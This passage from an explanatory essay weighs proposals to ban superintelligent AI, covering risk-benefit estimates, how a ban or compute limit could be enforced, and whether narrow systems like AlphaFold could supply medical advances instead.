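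A high estimate of the danger doesn't by itself justify a ban. By Bostrom's figures, the average living person would gain from a launch even at a 95% risk, if success brought 1,400 years of life. To prefer a ban, someone would have to think the risk is higher or the benefit smaller, care about future generations, or refuse to force such a gamble on others. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is higher, but many of their allies probably rely on the other reasons.

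### Could anyone enforce a ban?

A ban has to define what it forbids. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part is so broad that a court might apply it to models already on sale. A narrower definition would spare those models, but regulators might then not discover that a company was violating the ban until it had already built the forbidden system.

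Limits on chips are easier to check, but they weaken as AI methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, if a treaty limited computing power to a thousandth of what a dangerous system now needs, ten halvings would use up the margin in less than seven years. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want to outlaw research that makes AI more efficient. Such a law would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because researchers can share ideas by email.

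Sanders answers sceptics by pointing to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to give up a whole class of nuclear missiles even though their countries were each other's chief enemies. Their agreement shows that rivals can make such a bargain when both fear what will happen without one. But missiles earn no money in peacetime, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI would give up products that people want. It would also have to trust inspectors to find software as well as buildings.

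Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks AI can be built safely. A treaty that every country kept would remove the first reason. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause on the same condition; if he would not, China is not his main objection.

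### Medicine without superintelligence

People who want a ban still want AI to help find cures, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that they can have both. He thinks the danger comes from systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous all at once, and he would permit systems that lack at least one of these qualities. AlphaFold would be allowed because it is neither general nor autonomous.

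Narrow AI systems have achieved a good deal. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules to recognise those that stop bacteria growing. They then used it to search a library of known compounds and found halicin, an antibiotic that cured mice of infections resistant to many other drugs. Rentosertib and zasocitinib also came from AI built to design drugs, not from a general agent.

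Such systems don't need enormous data centres either. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which together had a peak speed no faster than eight of the best chips of 2024. Even Yudkowsky and Soares's limit would allow this training run.

If narrow AI could provide half of the medical benefit, slowing general AI would lead to half as many deaths. A two-year slowdown would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, instead of 1.6, to be worthwhile. Drugs from either kind of AI would have to go through the same trials, so in the early years general AI might not get drugs to patients much sooner.

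Narrow AI may not be able to provide half the gain. AlphaFold solved a problem that biologists had already worked on for fifty years, but Amodei expects most of the gain to come from AI that can think of new questions, design experiments and detect things nobody was looking for. The agents behind September's disputed enzyme discovery ran on a general model, and a program that only predicts protein shapes would not have found what they did, though the Copenhagen team might have published the discovery without any AI. Ageing is a harder test for narrow AI because it involves so many parts of the body at once that separate tools may not be enough.

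Narrow systems can also be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company took a model that they used to avoid toxic molecules and used it to search for them instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be deadlier. The researchers made none of them, which would have been much harder than generating the list. A government that slowed general AI and left medical AI alone would still have to decide who could use a model like that. Sanders and Casar's bill deals with this separately, by prohibiting the use of AI to design biological and nuclear weapons.
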